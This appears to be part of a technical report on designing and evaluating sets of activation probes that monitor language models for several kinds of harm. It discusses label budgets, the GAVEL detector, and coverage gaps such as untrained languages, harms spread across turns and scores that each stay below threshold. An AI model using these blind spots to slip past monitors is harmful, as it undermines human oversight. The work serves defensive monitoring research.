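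The value of modelling dependence also varies with how errors are counted. *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019) contrasts Hamming loss with subset 0/1 loss. Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, so one mistake among ten traits gives a loss of 0.1. Subset 0/1 loss treats the whole prediction as wrong if any label is wrong, so the same mistake gives a loss of 1. Minimising subset 0/1 loss requires the classifier to exploit dependence between labels. A developer who sends each alarm to a specialist reviewer mostly cares about errors per trait, and binary relevance suits that aim.

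A classifier chain passes one classifier's output to the next as an additional input. If a chain of linear probes passes on the raw fraud score, the phishing score becomes

w₂·h + a(w₁·h + b₁) + b₂ = (w₂ + a·w₁)·h + constant

This is still a linear probe, so the chain can't represent anything new. It can if it passes on the fraud probe's yes-or-no decision instead. But if the weight a is positive, a false fraud alarm then also raises the phishing score, so the two probes err together more often.

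### Missing labels

Joint training works best with a label for every trait on every text, which public datasets rarely provide. BeaverTails has about 364,000 question-answer pairs labeled with 14 harm categories, and AEGIS 2.0 has 26,000 interactions labeled with 12. WildJailbreak has 261,000 prompts but labels them only as harmful or benign. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used only harmful or benign labels when it evaluated its probes on each of the three datasets. This makes the labels compatible but discards the harm categories that a multi-label monitor needs.

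Treating a missing label as "no" creates false negatives in the training data. Suppose only 40% of fraud texts have a fraud label, and the rest count as not fraud. If the labels are missing at random, a text with a 90% chance of being fraud gets a learned probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. The ranking of texts stays the same, so a lower threshold can correct the problem.

In real data, however, which labels are missing depends on the dataset. If every text from a weapons dataset counts as "not fraud", the monitor can learn to give low fraud scores to anything written in that dataset's style, which no single threshold can correct.

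A masked loss leaves the missing labels out. With m_ik = 1 if text i has a label for trait k and 0 if it doesn't, the loss is

L = Σ_k [ Σ_i m_ik ℓ_k(i) / Σ_i m_ik ]

Dividing each trait's loss by its number of labels keeps the largest dataset from dominating. With linear probes, this loss again gives the same result as training each probe separately on its trait's labelled texts. With a shared body, we can use it to train U on all the datasets without making up negative labels.

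Masking doesn't reduce cross-talk directly, because the fraud output still gets no training signal from the weapons texts. To provide that signal, someone has to add the missing fraud labels. Ten datasets of 5,000 texts with one label each contain 50,000 labels, while labelling every text for all ten categories takes 500,000. A developer could begin with the weapons texts that score highest on the fraud probe, because these include both the cross-talk and the real cases of overlap. The developer should also label some randomly chosen texts, because labelling only high scorers would miss fraud that the probe doesn't recognise.

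### The price of a shared body

Adding a tenth independent probe may require stricter thresholds for the other nine but doesn't otherwise affect them. With a shared body, retraining for the tenth trait changes U, which can move all the scores and make all nine old thresholds wrong.

The developer can avoid this by freezing the body and training only the new output. The old scores then stay the same, but the new output can only use features that the body learned for other harms. A body trained on hate speech and threats may have discarded the information that distinguishes a harmless chemistry question from a dangerous one.

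Faults can spread in the same way. As described earlier, the harmful requests in AdvBench and the ordinary instructions in Alpaca differ in their final punctuation. If a developer trains an independent fraud probe on these datasets, only that probe learns to rely on punctuation. In a shared body, the fraud loss can create a punctuation feature in the hidden layer, and the other outputs can use it too. The outputs' false alarms would then coincide more often. Under the OR rule, overlapping false alarms raise the combined false alarm rate less than separate ones would, but one bad dataset could still degrade several outputs.

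Neither design allows a single threshold for all traits, partly because scores depend on how common each trait was in training. A logistic model's score includes the log odds of the trait in its training data. The log odds are 0 if half the examples are positive and −4.6 if 1% are, so equally strong evidence gives the rarer trait a score 4.6 lower.

Another option is to ask the model about each trait. Tillman and Mossing added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text and trained a probe on the resulting activations. These probes were more accurate than ordinary ones, especially with few training examples, but they require extra computation for every trait.

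The number of extra tokens depends on where the question is placed. If it appears only after the passage, the model can process the passage once for all categories. With ten categories, a 2,000-token passage and 30-token questions, this takes about 2,300 extra tokens. If the category also appears before the passage, the model has to process everything ten times, which takes more than 20,000 tokens. An ordinary probe needs no extra tokens.

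### GAVEL: 23 elements and nine rules

Logical rules can cover a new harm without retraining anything. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained one multi-label detector for 23 "cognitive elements", simple parts of what a model is doing or discussing. These are seven instructions to the user (such as to click a link or send money), three tasks (such as creating content), six behaviours (such as making threats) and seven topics (such as taxation).

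GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts for each element. The researchers asked Mistral-7B, an open model, to think about the element while revising each text, and saved activations from the tokens it generated. They then used binary cross-entropy to train a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token and has one output per element. The network added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B took per token.

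GAVEL has the missing-label problem in its training data. Each text is labeled 1 for its own element and 0 for the other 22, even if it also contains some of them. One threat example, "You will regret this unless you pay me," demands payment but is labeled 0 for telling someone to send money. The detector can still report several elements at once. In 54% of the malicious dialogues it caught, at least one token had more than one active element, but this figure doesn't show how often all of them were correct.

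An element counts as present in a conversation if its score passes a threshold on any token in a chosen window, usually the whole conversation. Nine Boolean rules then combine the elements, one for each category of misuse. The phishing rule is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

The table applies the rule to three invented conversations.

| Conversation | Creates content | Click or enter | Provide or give | Personal information | Alarm |
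|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a fake bank email asking for a password | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Answers a question about what counts as personal data | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Writes a charity newsletter with a "click to donate" link | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The AND prevents an alarm in the second conversation, which a detector for the topic alone would flag. But the rule has no element for deception, so the detector also flags the newsletter if it applies the definitions literally.

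How much an AND helps depends on how often harmless conversations contain each element. If each of the four elements is wrongly detected in 5% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, the phishing rule flags 0.05 × (1 − 0.95³), or about 0.7%, of them. If 60% of those conversations actually involve creating content and the other three rates stay at 5%, the rule flags 8.6%.

An experiment with GPT-4 suggests that the written definitions behind GAVEL's rules are too broad in at least one case. The elections rule combines creating content with electoral politics, which also describes a neutral article about a vote. When GPT-4 judged the dialogues using these definitions, it flagged 30% of harmless conversations about elections. Without the definitions it flagged none, but it also caught fewer violations (66% instead of 85%). GAVEL flagged only 1% of the harmless conversations,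 so it probably detects something narrower than the definitions describe.

### GAVEL against a classifier for misuse categories

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested whether small elements work better than whole categories by comparing GAVEL with one activation classifier trained directly on the nine categories. For each category, they tested 500 harmless dialogues on closely related topics. The first two columns of figures below give the false-positive rates from this comparison. The last column gives GAVEL's rates from a separate experiment that compared types of activations, using the same type as in the main test.

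| Category | Category classifier | GAVEL, main test | GAVEL, activation experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| SQL injection (database attacks) | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Delusional thinking | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Racism | 2% | 0% | 9% |
| Tax scams | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Romance scams | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 0% | 0% | 14% |
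| Average | 7% | 0.4% | 2.7% |

In the main test, phishing and elections account for about three-quarters of the difference between the two averages. The category classifier's AUROC was 0.89 for phishing and 0.90 for elections, while GAVEL's was 0.99 for both, so thresholds alone don't explain these two differences. Across all nine categories, the average AUROCs were closer, at 0.97 for the classifier and 0.99 for GAVEL.

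GAVEL's advantage looks less secure in the activation experiment, where GAVEL's rates for racism and shopping scams are well above the category classifier's. But the comparison with GPT-4 puts the same two GAVEL rates at 2% and 4%. Different thresholds or training runs could produce this variation, which is as large as many of the differences the main test was meant to measure.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using elements and rules. The category classifier was multi-class, so it chose one category per text. It was trained on 9,000 malicious dialogues, 1,000 per category, while GAVEL was trained on short texts about single elements, and the two used different prompts to produce the activations. A classifier trained only to distinguish phishing from eight other kinds of misuse may not learn to distinguish it from an ordinary business email. Nine sigmoid outputs trained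 with harmless emails as negatives might have done much better.

The test dialogues were synthetic too. GPT-4.1 wrote both the element texts and the dialogues, and GPT-5 checked the dialogues. The researchers also used 50 malicious dialogues per category to set thresholds, leaving 100 for the test. GAVEL may have benefited from similarities among its training, calibration and test texts.

Results on more ordinary conversations favour the category classifier. The researchers ran the detectors on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a set of dialogues with an AI assistant, and DialogSum, a set of everyday dialogues. The table also includes Legilimens, a detector that gives a single harm score. The researchers trained it on 9,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless dialogues, using activations from Llama 2.

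| Detector | Related harmless dialogues, average | UltraChat | DialogSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Category classifier | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Legilimens | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The systems' false-alarm rates on UltraChat rank in the reverse of their order on related dialogues. If 2% of a developer's harmless traffic resembled the related dialogues and the rest resembled UltraChat, GAVEL would flag about 8.6% of all harmless traffic, the category classifier about 3.1% and Legilimens only 1.4%. But nearly all of Legilimens' false alarms would affect users with legitimate questions about sensitive topics.

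GAVEL's 8.8% false-positive rate is less surprising as a total for nine rules. If the rules erred independently and equally often, a rate of only about 1% each would produce that total. UltraChat's many writing requests may also satisfy the "create content" half of several rules, which would make those rules' false alarms overlap.

GAVEL's main practical advantage is that a developer can write a rule for a new harm from existing elements and use it immediately. If the harm needs a new element, the shared detector has to be retrained, which affects the existing thresholds. Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that writes elements, rules and training texts automatically. On samples from external benchmarks, the resulting detectors caught 76% of phishing cases, 97% of political-risk cases and 91% to 98% of hate speech. These results don't include false-positive rates, so we can't tell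 from them whether the automatic rules are too broad.

### Fitting a set of probes together

Under the OR rule, what matters is the verdict of the whole set, but independent training optimises each probe alone. A method in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) builds the OR rule into training. It fits K probes to one trait, such as harmfulness, and flags a token if any probe's score is above zero. Harmless tokens have to satisfy every probe, while a harmful token only has to violate one. Leaving out the penalties on large weights and activations, the loss is

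(1/|B|) Σ_(t in B) Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(t)) + (2/|H|) Σ_(t in H) max(0, 1 − z_k*(t))

B is the set of harmless tokens and H is the set of harmful ones. z_k(t) is the score of probe k on token t, and k* is the probe assigned to catch a given harmful token. The procedure chooses k* during training, so nobody has to label types of harm.

Suppose three probes score a harmless token at −2, −0.5 and 0.3. Each score should be −1 or lower, so the losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.3. Now suppose they score a harmful token at −3, 0.4 and −2, and the second probe is responsible for it. That probe's score should be at least 1, so the loss is 0.6 before the factor of 2. The other two probes incur no loss for missing the token, which lets each specialise in part of the harmful data. Each probe cuts off one side of the activation space, and the remaining region, a polytope, counts as harmless.

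The loss on harmless tokens sums the probes' errors, so a token flagged by 16 probes adds about as much to it as 16 tokens flagged by one probe each. The loss therefore controls something closer to the sum of the probes' false-positive rates than to the overall rate. To reduce the overall rate, a developer could penalise only the highest score on each harmless token.

The main experiments used 16 probes with a non-linear layer in front. Before fine-tuning, this set did not detect harm noticeably better than a single linear probe. The experiments aimed to fine-tune models against the probes, and using a set helped in some of those tests. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. For harmfulness, results with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 probes largely overlapped, and 64 did only slightly better.

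These experiments covered one trait at a time, so they don't show how the method would work as a monitor for many harms. If it were extended with fixed assignments, such as weapons texts to a weapons probe and fraud texts to a fraud probe, the loss for linear probes would again split into one part per probe. The result would be the same as training the probes separately with shared harmless texts. Any benefit would have to come from learned assignments or a shared layer. Learned assignments could be useful for a broad category such as fraud, where one probe might specialise in fake invoices and another in romance scams.

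### Dividing a label budget

If separate probes don't learn from each other's labels, the developer has to decide how many labels each trait gets. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study from the University of Washington and Anthropic, measured how probe error falls with more labels and larger models. Wu and Wei built six datasets with up to a million labels each and trained probes on 20 models from five families. Their examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a request about printing passable "twenty pound" notes and one about "stage money" notes.

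Their measure of error is 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0. With plenty of labels, the error reaches a floor that falls as a power of model size:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted for each task and model family. For D labels, the error of probes that read all layers is roughly

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

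B is another fitted constant. The probe covers half the distance from chance to its floor after B/√N labels, so larger models need fewer.

The table gives the number of labels that probes on two Qwen2.5 models needed to reach an error of 0.10, which is an AUROC of 0.90.

| Task | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 920 | 120 |
| Agreement with false claims | 3,000 | 780 |
| Harmful requests hidden in documents or tool outputs | 8,200 | 1,300 |
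| False statements | not reached | 2,900 |
| Harmful requests inside jailbreaks | not reached | 20,000 |
| Whether content breaks a given policy clause | 220,000 | 88,000 |

An equal split would waste many labels. For the 72B model, reaching 0.10 on all six tasks takes about 113,000 labels, 78% of them for policy violations. Dividing the same total equally gives each task about 18,900 labels, which is slightly too few for jailbreaks, far too few for policy violations and more than 150 times the number needed for harmful requests.

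Even a million labels did not bring the error for jailbreaks or false statements down to 0.10 on the 7B model. Wu and Wei use their laws to choose between more labels and a larger model, but a developer who monitors an existing model can't choose its size. Once more labels would barely reduce a probe's error, the remaining budget is better spent on another trait or a different kind of monitor.

If the goal is the lowest average error, the formula implies a square-root rule. Let D₀ = B/√N be the number of labels that takes a trait halfway to its floor. Setting the benefit of one more label equal across traits makes D₀ + D proportional to

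√(weight × (0.5 − floor) × D₀)

where the weight reflects the severity of the harm. The table divides 5,000 labels between two invented traits of equal weight, both with a floor of 0.05. The easy one has D₀ = 100 and the hard one D₀ = 1,600.

| Split | Labels (easy, hard) | Error (easy) | Error (hard) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2,500, 2,500 | 0.067 | 0.226 | 0.146 |
| Proportional to D₀ | 294, 4,706 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
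| Square-root rule | 1,240, 3,760 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.134 |

The hard trait should get about three times as many labels as the easy one, even though it takes 16 times as many to get halfway. Dividing the labels in proportion to difficulty makes the two errors equal, but their average is higher than with an equal split. A developer who needs every probe to meet a minimum standard may prefer the proportional split.

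The number of labels per trait also affects which probe to use. With fewer than about 9,100 labels, a simple linear probe on the last token detected false statements on Qwen2.5-32B better than a probe that reads all layers. With more labels, the all-layer probe did better. If the same held for other traits, a developer who split 20,000 labels evenly among ten traits would do better with simple probes, because each trait would get 2,000 labels. With two traits, each would get 10,000, and all-layer probes would do better.

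Developers have to estimate the constants from their own models and tasks. At 8 billion parameters, the all-layer probe for false statements gets halfway to its floor with about 140 labels in the Qwen3.5 family and about 1,200 in Qwen2.5. The formula also fits some tasks poorly, with errors of up to 0.12 for harmful requests. The laws Wu and Wei fitted to smaller models predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases at the largest number of labels. A developer can fit similar curves to small labelled samples of each trait before ordering the remaining labels.

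A developer who uses AUROC to plan how many labels each trait needs can still misallocate them if the monitor has to work at a 1% false-positive rate. The developer should therefore check on a pilot sample which traits gain recall at that rate from more labels. Learning curves may also differ between the study's carefully matched pairs and the less tidy examples in live traffic.

The same budget covers more traits if they can share data. Wu and Wei placed the same pairs of harmful and harmless requests inside 261 jailbreak wrappers and 65 templates for attacks hidden in documents and tool outputs. One labelled pair could provide examples for three tasks, which helps separate probes as much as a joint monitor. The labels can be reused because the wrapper doesn't change whether the request is harmful, but a fraud label can't be reused as a weapons label.

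A shared body would help further if it reduced the number of labels needed to get halfway to the floor. To test this, a researcher could train a joint monitor and separate probes on the same partly labelled texts, using the same layers and harmless examples. They could then plot each trait's recall against the number of labels, at a fixed overall false-positive rate. If the joint monitor reached the same recall with half the labels, that could justify the extra work of recalibrating every output after each change. The comparison should include traits with very few labels, where a shared body can help most, and should check that gains for those traits don't lower recall for the others.

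## Tests on harms the probes were not trained on

All the designs in the last section learn from labelled examples, so they can miss harms unlike those examples. A coverage gap is harmful behaviour that no detector in the set reliably catches. The table gives an invented example of each kind.

| Coverage gap | Example |
|---|---|
| No probe for the harm | The set covers weapons, fraud and hate, and a user wants help stalking a former partner |
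| Unfamiliar form or language | A fraud probe trained on English chats receives a plan for a scam in Amharic |
| Parts that each stay below threshold | A letter is slightly threatening, slightly deceptive and slightly invasive of privacy |
| Harm spread over turns or sessions | A user asks for one friendly message a day, and together the messages make up a romance scam |
| Signal at a layer or token the probe doesn't read | A dangerous question comes early in a long prompt, and the probe reads only the last token |

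Developers sometimes learn only after release that they lack a probe for a harm. The letter in the third row is a problem even for a developer who has all the relevant probes. Suppose each of the three probes has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on harmless text, and raises an alarm above 2.33, which flags 1% of that text. A letter that scores 1.8 on all three raises no alarm, but its scores sum to 5.4. If the probes' scores on harmless text are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73, so the letter is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean and a threshold on the sum that flags 1% of harmless text would catch it. If the scores correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation is 2.45, so the letter is only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean and a threshold reset to flag 1% would miss it.

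To detect the romance scam, the developer would have to combine each user's scores over time, which gives frequent users more chances of a false alarm. None of the studies below tests for harm spread over multiple sessions.

### Why random splits overstate coverage

Researchers usually test a probe on a random share of their examples, held out from training. Most test examples then closely resemble training examples, because they come from the same dataset and often the same template. Suppose every harmless example is a business email and every harmful one is a role-play prompt. A probe that learns to classify all emails as harmless would get a perfect score on the held-out examples but miss fraudulent emails.

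In leave-one-category-out testing, the researcher trains a probe on every category but one, tests it on the omitted category, and repeats this for each category in turn. A category can be a dataset, a language, a style of attack or a type of harm, and the choice determines which kind of coverage gap the test can detect.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this test to linear probes, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The harmful prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other data that the model processes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

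A probe could easily learn to recognize which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether the prompt was harmful. A simple classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activations 89% of the time. Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so for those datasets, knowing the dataset was enough to know the label.

Some of the drop could come from differences in scale between the probes' scores. Fomin pooled the scores of separately trained probes, and if one probe gives higher scores to everything, the pooled AUROC falls even when that probe ranks its own test set well. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how ordinary typos break probes, avoids this by calculating AUROC within each held-out dataset that has both classes. Its best probe's AUROC still fell from 0.998 to an average of 0.918, so the probes do rank unfamiliar prompts less well.

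Recall varied widely around these averages. At a threshold that flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, Fomin's probes caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. Recall also varied by model. On InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the output of software tools, it was 98.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0% for Qwen-3.5-2B.

Fomin then held out whole categories. The table shows the share of prompts in each category that the probes classified correctly.

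| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other in activation space, so when Fomin held out only one, training on the other partly compensated. With both held out, probes trained on jailbreaks and injections missed more than half of the plain harmful requests. The jailbreak and injection results hardly changed, which suggests that training on one dataset in those categories had done little to help probes detect the others.

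Probes trained on a single harmful dataset do much worse on harms they were not trained on. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that scored about 99% on their own dataset caught between 0% and 42% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, and none changed accuracy by more than two points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. The dataset directions evidently overlap with the ones the probe uses to detect attacks, so a developer can't delete the shortcut without hurting detection.

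Fomin's categories are mostly styles of attack, so the results don't show whether a probe trained on weapons and hate would catch fraud. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tests this more directly, but on a text classifier for harmful chat. It trained the classifier on four types of harm and tested it on the fifth. All the held-out scores were below the ordinary ones, so transfer between harms was only partial. The same test on activation probes would be more useful to a developer who runs several of them. Fixed test sets also can't show how well a monitor works against people who try to evade it.

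### Signals at other layers and tokens

A probe in one place in a model can miss a harm that a probe elsewhere in the same model would catch. Fomin read the activations at several layers, both at the end of the user's request and just before the reply. The table gives the share of prompts classified correctly in three datasets, each held out from training. LLMail and BIPIA contain indirect injections.

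| Held-out dataset | Layer 31, end of request | Layer 31, just before reply | Layer 25, end of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 43% | 65% | 45% |
| LLMail | 71% | 29% | 72% |
| BIPIA | 63% | 63% | 14% |

No position is best for all three datasets. A developer who chose the position using HarmBench would read the activations just before the reply and miss most of the LLMail attacks. Running probes at both positions might cover both datasets, but the second probe needs its own false-alarm allowance.

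### The high-stakes probe as a general detector

The best-known case for a general probe comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who wanted to detect high-stakes interactions on any subject. These are interactions in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training examples from fields such as healthcare, finance and education, removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily, and trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B.

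The probes were tested on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and records of software tool use. The results given earlier, a mean AUROC above 0.91 and 43% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, come from these datasets. The best language-model monitor had 55% recall at the same false-positive rate.

In a post about the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, these AUROCs would correspond to recalls of about 33%, 45% and 63% at a 1% false-positive rate. This conversion is only rough, given the measured recall of 43%, but even with 256 examples the probe would probably miss a substantial share of cases at that false-positive rate.

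The test was easier than live traffic in one respect, because the researchers discarded conversations with middling or uncertain stakes. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. People agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other.

A conversation can also be high-stakes without being harmful. A patient's question about a drug overdose is legitimate, but the study counts an alarm on it as correct because it is high-stakes. If 5% of harmless conversations are high-stakes, and the probe flags 43% of those and 1% of the rest, it flags 3.1% of all harmless conversations. The probe also reacts to single words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

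### What later work found about general probes

Later results on the same concept vary widely. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained high-stakes probes on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using part of the same data. On Anthropic-HH, a set of real conversations with an AI assistant, AUROC was 0.20 to 0.28 lower than on familiar data, and the best probe reached 0.774.

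Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, got much better results with Gemma-3-27B on four of the original six datasets. The mean AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on which model wrote the 590 training examples. It rose to between 0.93 and 0.95 when the prompt used to generate the examples described the kinds of conversation in the test. Part of a general probe's success can therefore come from training on examples written to resemble the conversations it is tested on.

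Checkervarty also ran a leave-one-kind-out test on three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies harmful to a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each concept has four to six kinds of conversation. For each kind, Checkervarty trained one probe on all the kinds and another on all but that one, then compared how much each set of examples raised AUROC on that kind. The table gives medians for synthetic and real examples. The last two columns show the AUROC of probes trained on one kind and tested on the others.

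| Concept | Gain kept, synthetic | Gain kept, real | One kind to others, synthetic | One kind to others, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 90% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | about 67% | 51% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

If the full training set raises AUROC from 0.60 to 0.90, a probe that keeps 76% of the gain reaches about 0.83. A high-stakes probe loses little when one kind of conversation is missing from its training data, while a probe for harmful replies loses noticeably more. Two of the four high-stakes datasets are medical, which may make high-stakes conversations look more uniform than they are.

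Angles between directions did not predict these differences. The directions for different kinds of conversation were about equally close to perpendicular for all three concepts, but a probe trained on one kind worked well on the others for only some of the concepts.

Once a gap is found, a few examples of the right kind may do much to close it. Checkervarty's probes got half of their eventual gain from only 7 to 17 such examples. That gain was measured in AUROC, so improving recall at a strict threshold may take more examples.

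A general probe has particular trouble separating harmful requests from legitimate work on the same material. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested general harm probes on 70 harmful requests and 70 matched harmless ones. A harmful request can score above its harmless partner but below the harmless partner of another request. A single threshold for all subjects will then miss some harmful requests or block some legitimate ones. A narrow probe can have a threshold set for its own subject, which avoids part of this problem.

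### Languages

Most probes are trained on English text, so unfamiliar languages are a likely gap. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained harmfulness probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine other languages. They did this with an easy prompt set that combines AdvBench requests with ordinary Alpaca instructions, and with a hard set that uses XSTest, in which harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The table shows AUROCs for five languages on Qwen2.5-7B.

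| Language | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe is close to chance in Amharic on the hard set, although its results on the easy set suggest that it works in every language. AUROC fell from the easy to the hard set by an average of 0.017 in the three languages with the most training data and by 0.276 in the three with the least. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results.

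Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop. Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and measured how well they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Another possible cause is that the model splits some languages into many more tokens. Telugu takes about eight tokens per English word on Qwen. But Hindi takes about as many tokens as Amharic and had a much smaller drop. Nine languages are too few to separate the explanations.

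The harmful prompts also differ between the easy and hard sets, so the harmless prompts may not cause the whole difference in results. The paper describes the "harmful" half of its XSTest data as safe requests. This is probably a mistake, because the paper used 200 of these prompts and XSTest has 200 unsafe ones. If the description is correct, the hard test doesn't measure harm detection at all.

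If the result holds, a whole set of English-trained probes could fail together. A second fraud probe would add little on Amharic text if both were trained only on English, so the developer would gain more from adding Amharic examples to the first probe's training data. Those examples should include harmless texts on sensitive subjects, because ordinary instructions would hide the problem in training as they do in testing.

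### Random audits of unflagged traffic

Held-out tests require examples of the harm left out of training, so they can't cover harms that nobody has thought of. To look for those, a developer can have reviewers read a random sample of the conversations that no probe flagged. If x of the n conversations they read are harmful, and N conversations were unflagged in total, the estimated number of harmful conversations missed is N·x/n.

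Reviewers need large random samples to find rare harms. Suppose a million unflagged conversations contain ten harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If the reviewers find none, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful conversations is about 3/n, where n is the sample size. Here that is 0.03%, so they can't rule out that the monitor missed as many as 300 harmful conversations in the million, rather than ten.

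Developers can try to save effort by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and 990 of the other 990,000. If they find five harmful conversations in the first sample and none in the second, they would estimate that the probes missed 50. But the 95% upper limit for the low-scoring group alone is about 3,000. This method works well for near misses but badly for harms that the probes don't recognise at all, because those probably have low scores.

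Reviewers' mistakes also matter when harm is rare. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, give a standard correction for an imperfect medical test. In this report's terms, it is

true share = (share called harmful − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose an automated reviewer calls 12 of 10,000 conversations harmful, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Corrected for these error rates, the share of harmful conversations is 0.0002/0.899, or about 0.022%. In a million conversations, that is about 220 missed cases, instead of the 1,200 implied by the uncorrected count. But if the reviewer's false-positive rate were 0.12%, the estimate would be zero, so the developer needs to know that rate precisely or have people confirm each case.

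### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture uses the number of cases that two detectors both found to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that disease surveillance systems can take the place of the catches. Probes or other monitors could also be used this way.

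Suppose the first detector finds 60 harmful conversations, the second finds 50, and 30 are in both groups. The second detector found 30 of the first one's 60 cases, so its recall on those is 50%. If it has the same recall on all harmful conversations, its 50 cases are half of the total, which must be 100:

N = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different cases, so they missed an estimated 20. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of this estimate adjusted for small samples, which here gives (61 × 51)/31 − 1 ≈ 99 cases in total. The 95% interval is about 84 to 115, so the detectors could have missed from 4 to 35 cases even if every assumption holds.

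The method assumes that the population doesn't change between counts, that the developer can match cases correctly, that the detectors work independently, and that each detector is equally likely to find every case. The last two assumptions are the hardest to meet. Suppose 100 harmful conversations are in English and another 100 are in Amharic. One detector finds 60 of the English conversations and the other finds 50, with 30 found by both. Neither finds any of the Amharic ones. The estimated total is 100, but the true total is 200 and the detectors missed 120.

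Positive correlation makes the estimate too low because the estimated total is divided by the overlap, and detectors that find the same easy cases overlap more than they would by chance. The size of the error depends on the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second detector finds a case the first one found, divided by the odds that it finds a case the first one missed. With the same counts of 60, 50 and 30, the true number missed is 20 times the odds ratio.

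| Odds ratio | Correlation between detections | True number missed | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 40 | 120 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 120 | 200 |

Every row has the same two counts and the same overlap, so the developer can't use them to tell which row is right. In Karne's experiment, described earlier, most pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. For detectors that share misses in this way, the estimate of 20 is better read as a rough minimum.

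A third detector allows some checks for dependence between detectors. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because assessing the dependence between sources always requires an additional one. Even three detectors don't help with a harm that none of them can detect.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a related problem, counting the actions of AI agents that were missing from every log. The main experiment used two activity logs and a record of the system's final state. The researcher stopped the data relays for both activity logs at the same time. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs with all three sources, but in only 10 with the two activity logs alone. A developer should likewise choose detectors that fail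 for different reasons, such as a probe, a text classifier and complaints from victims.

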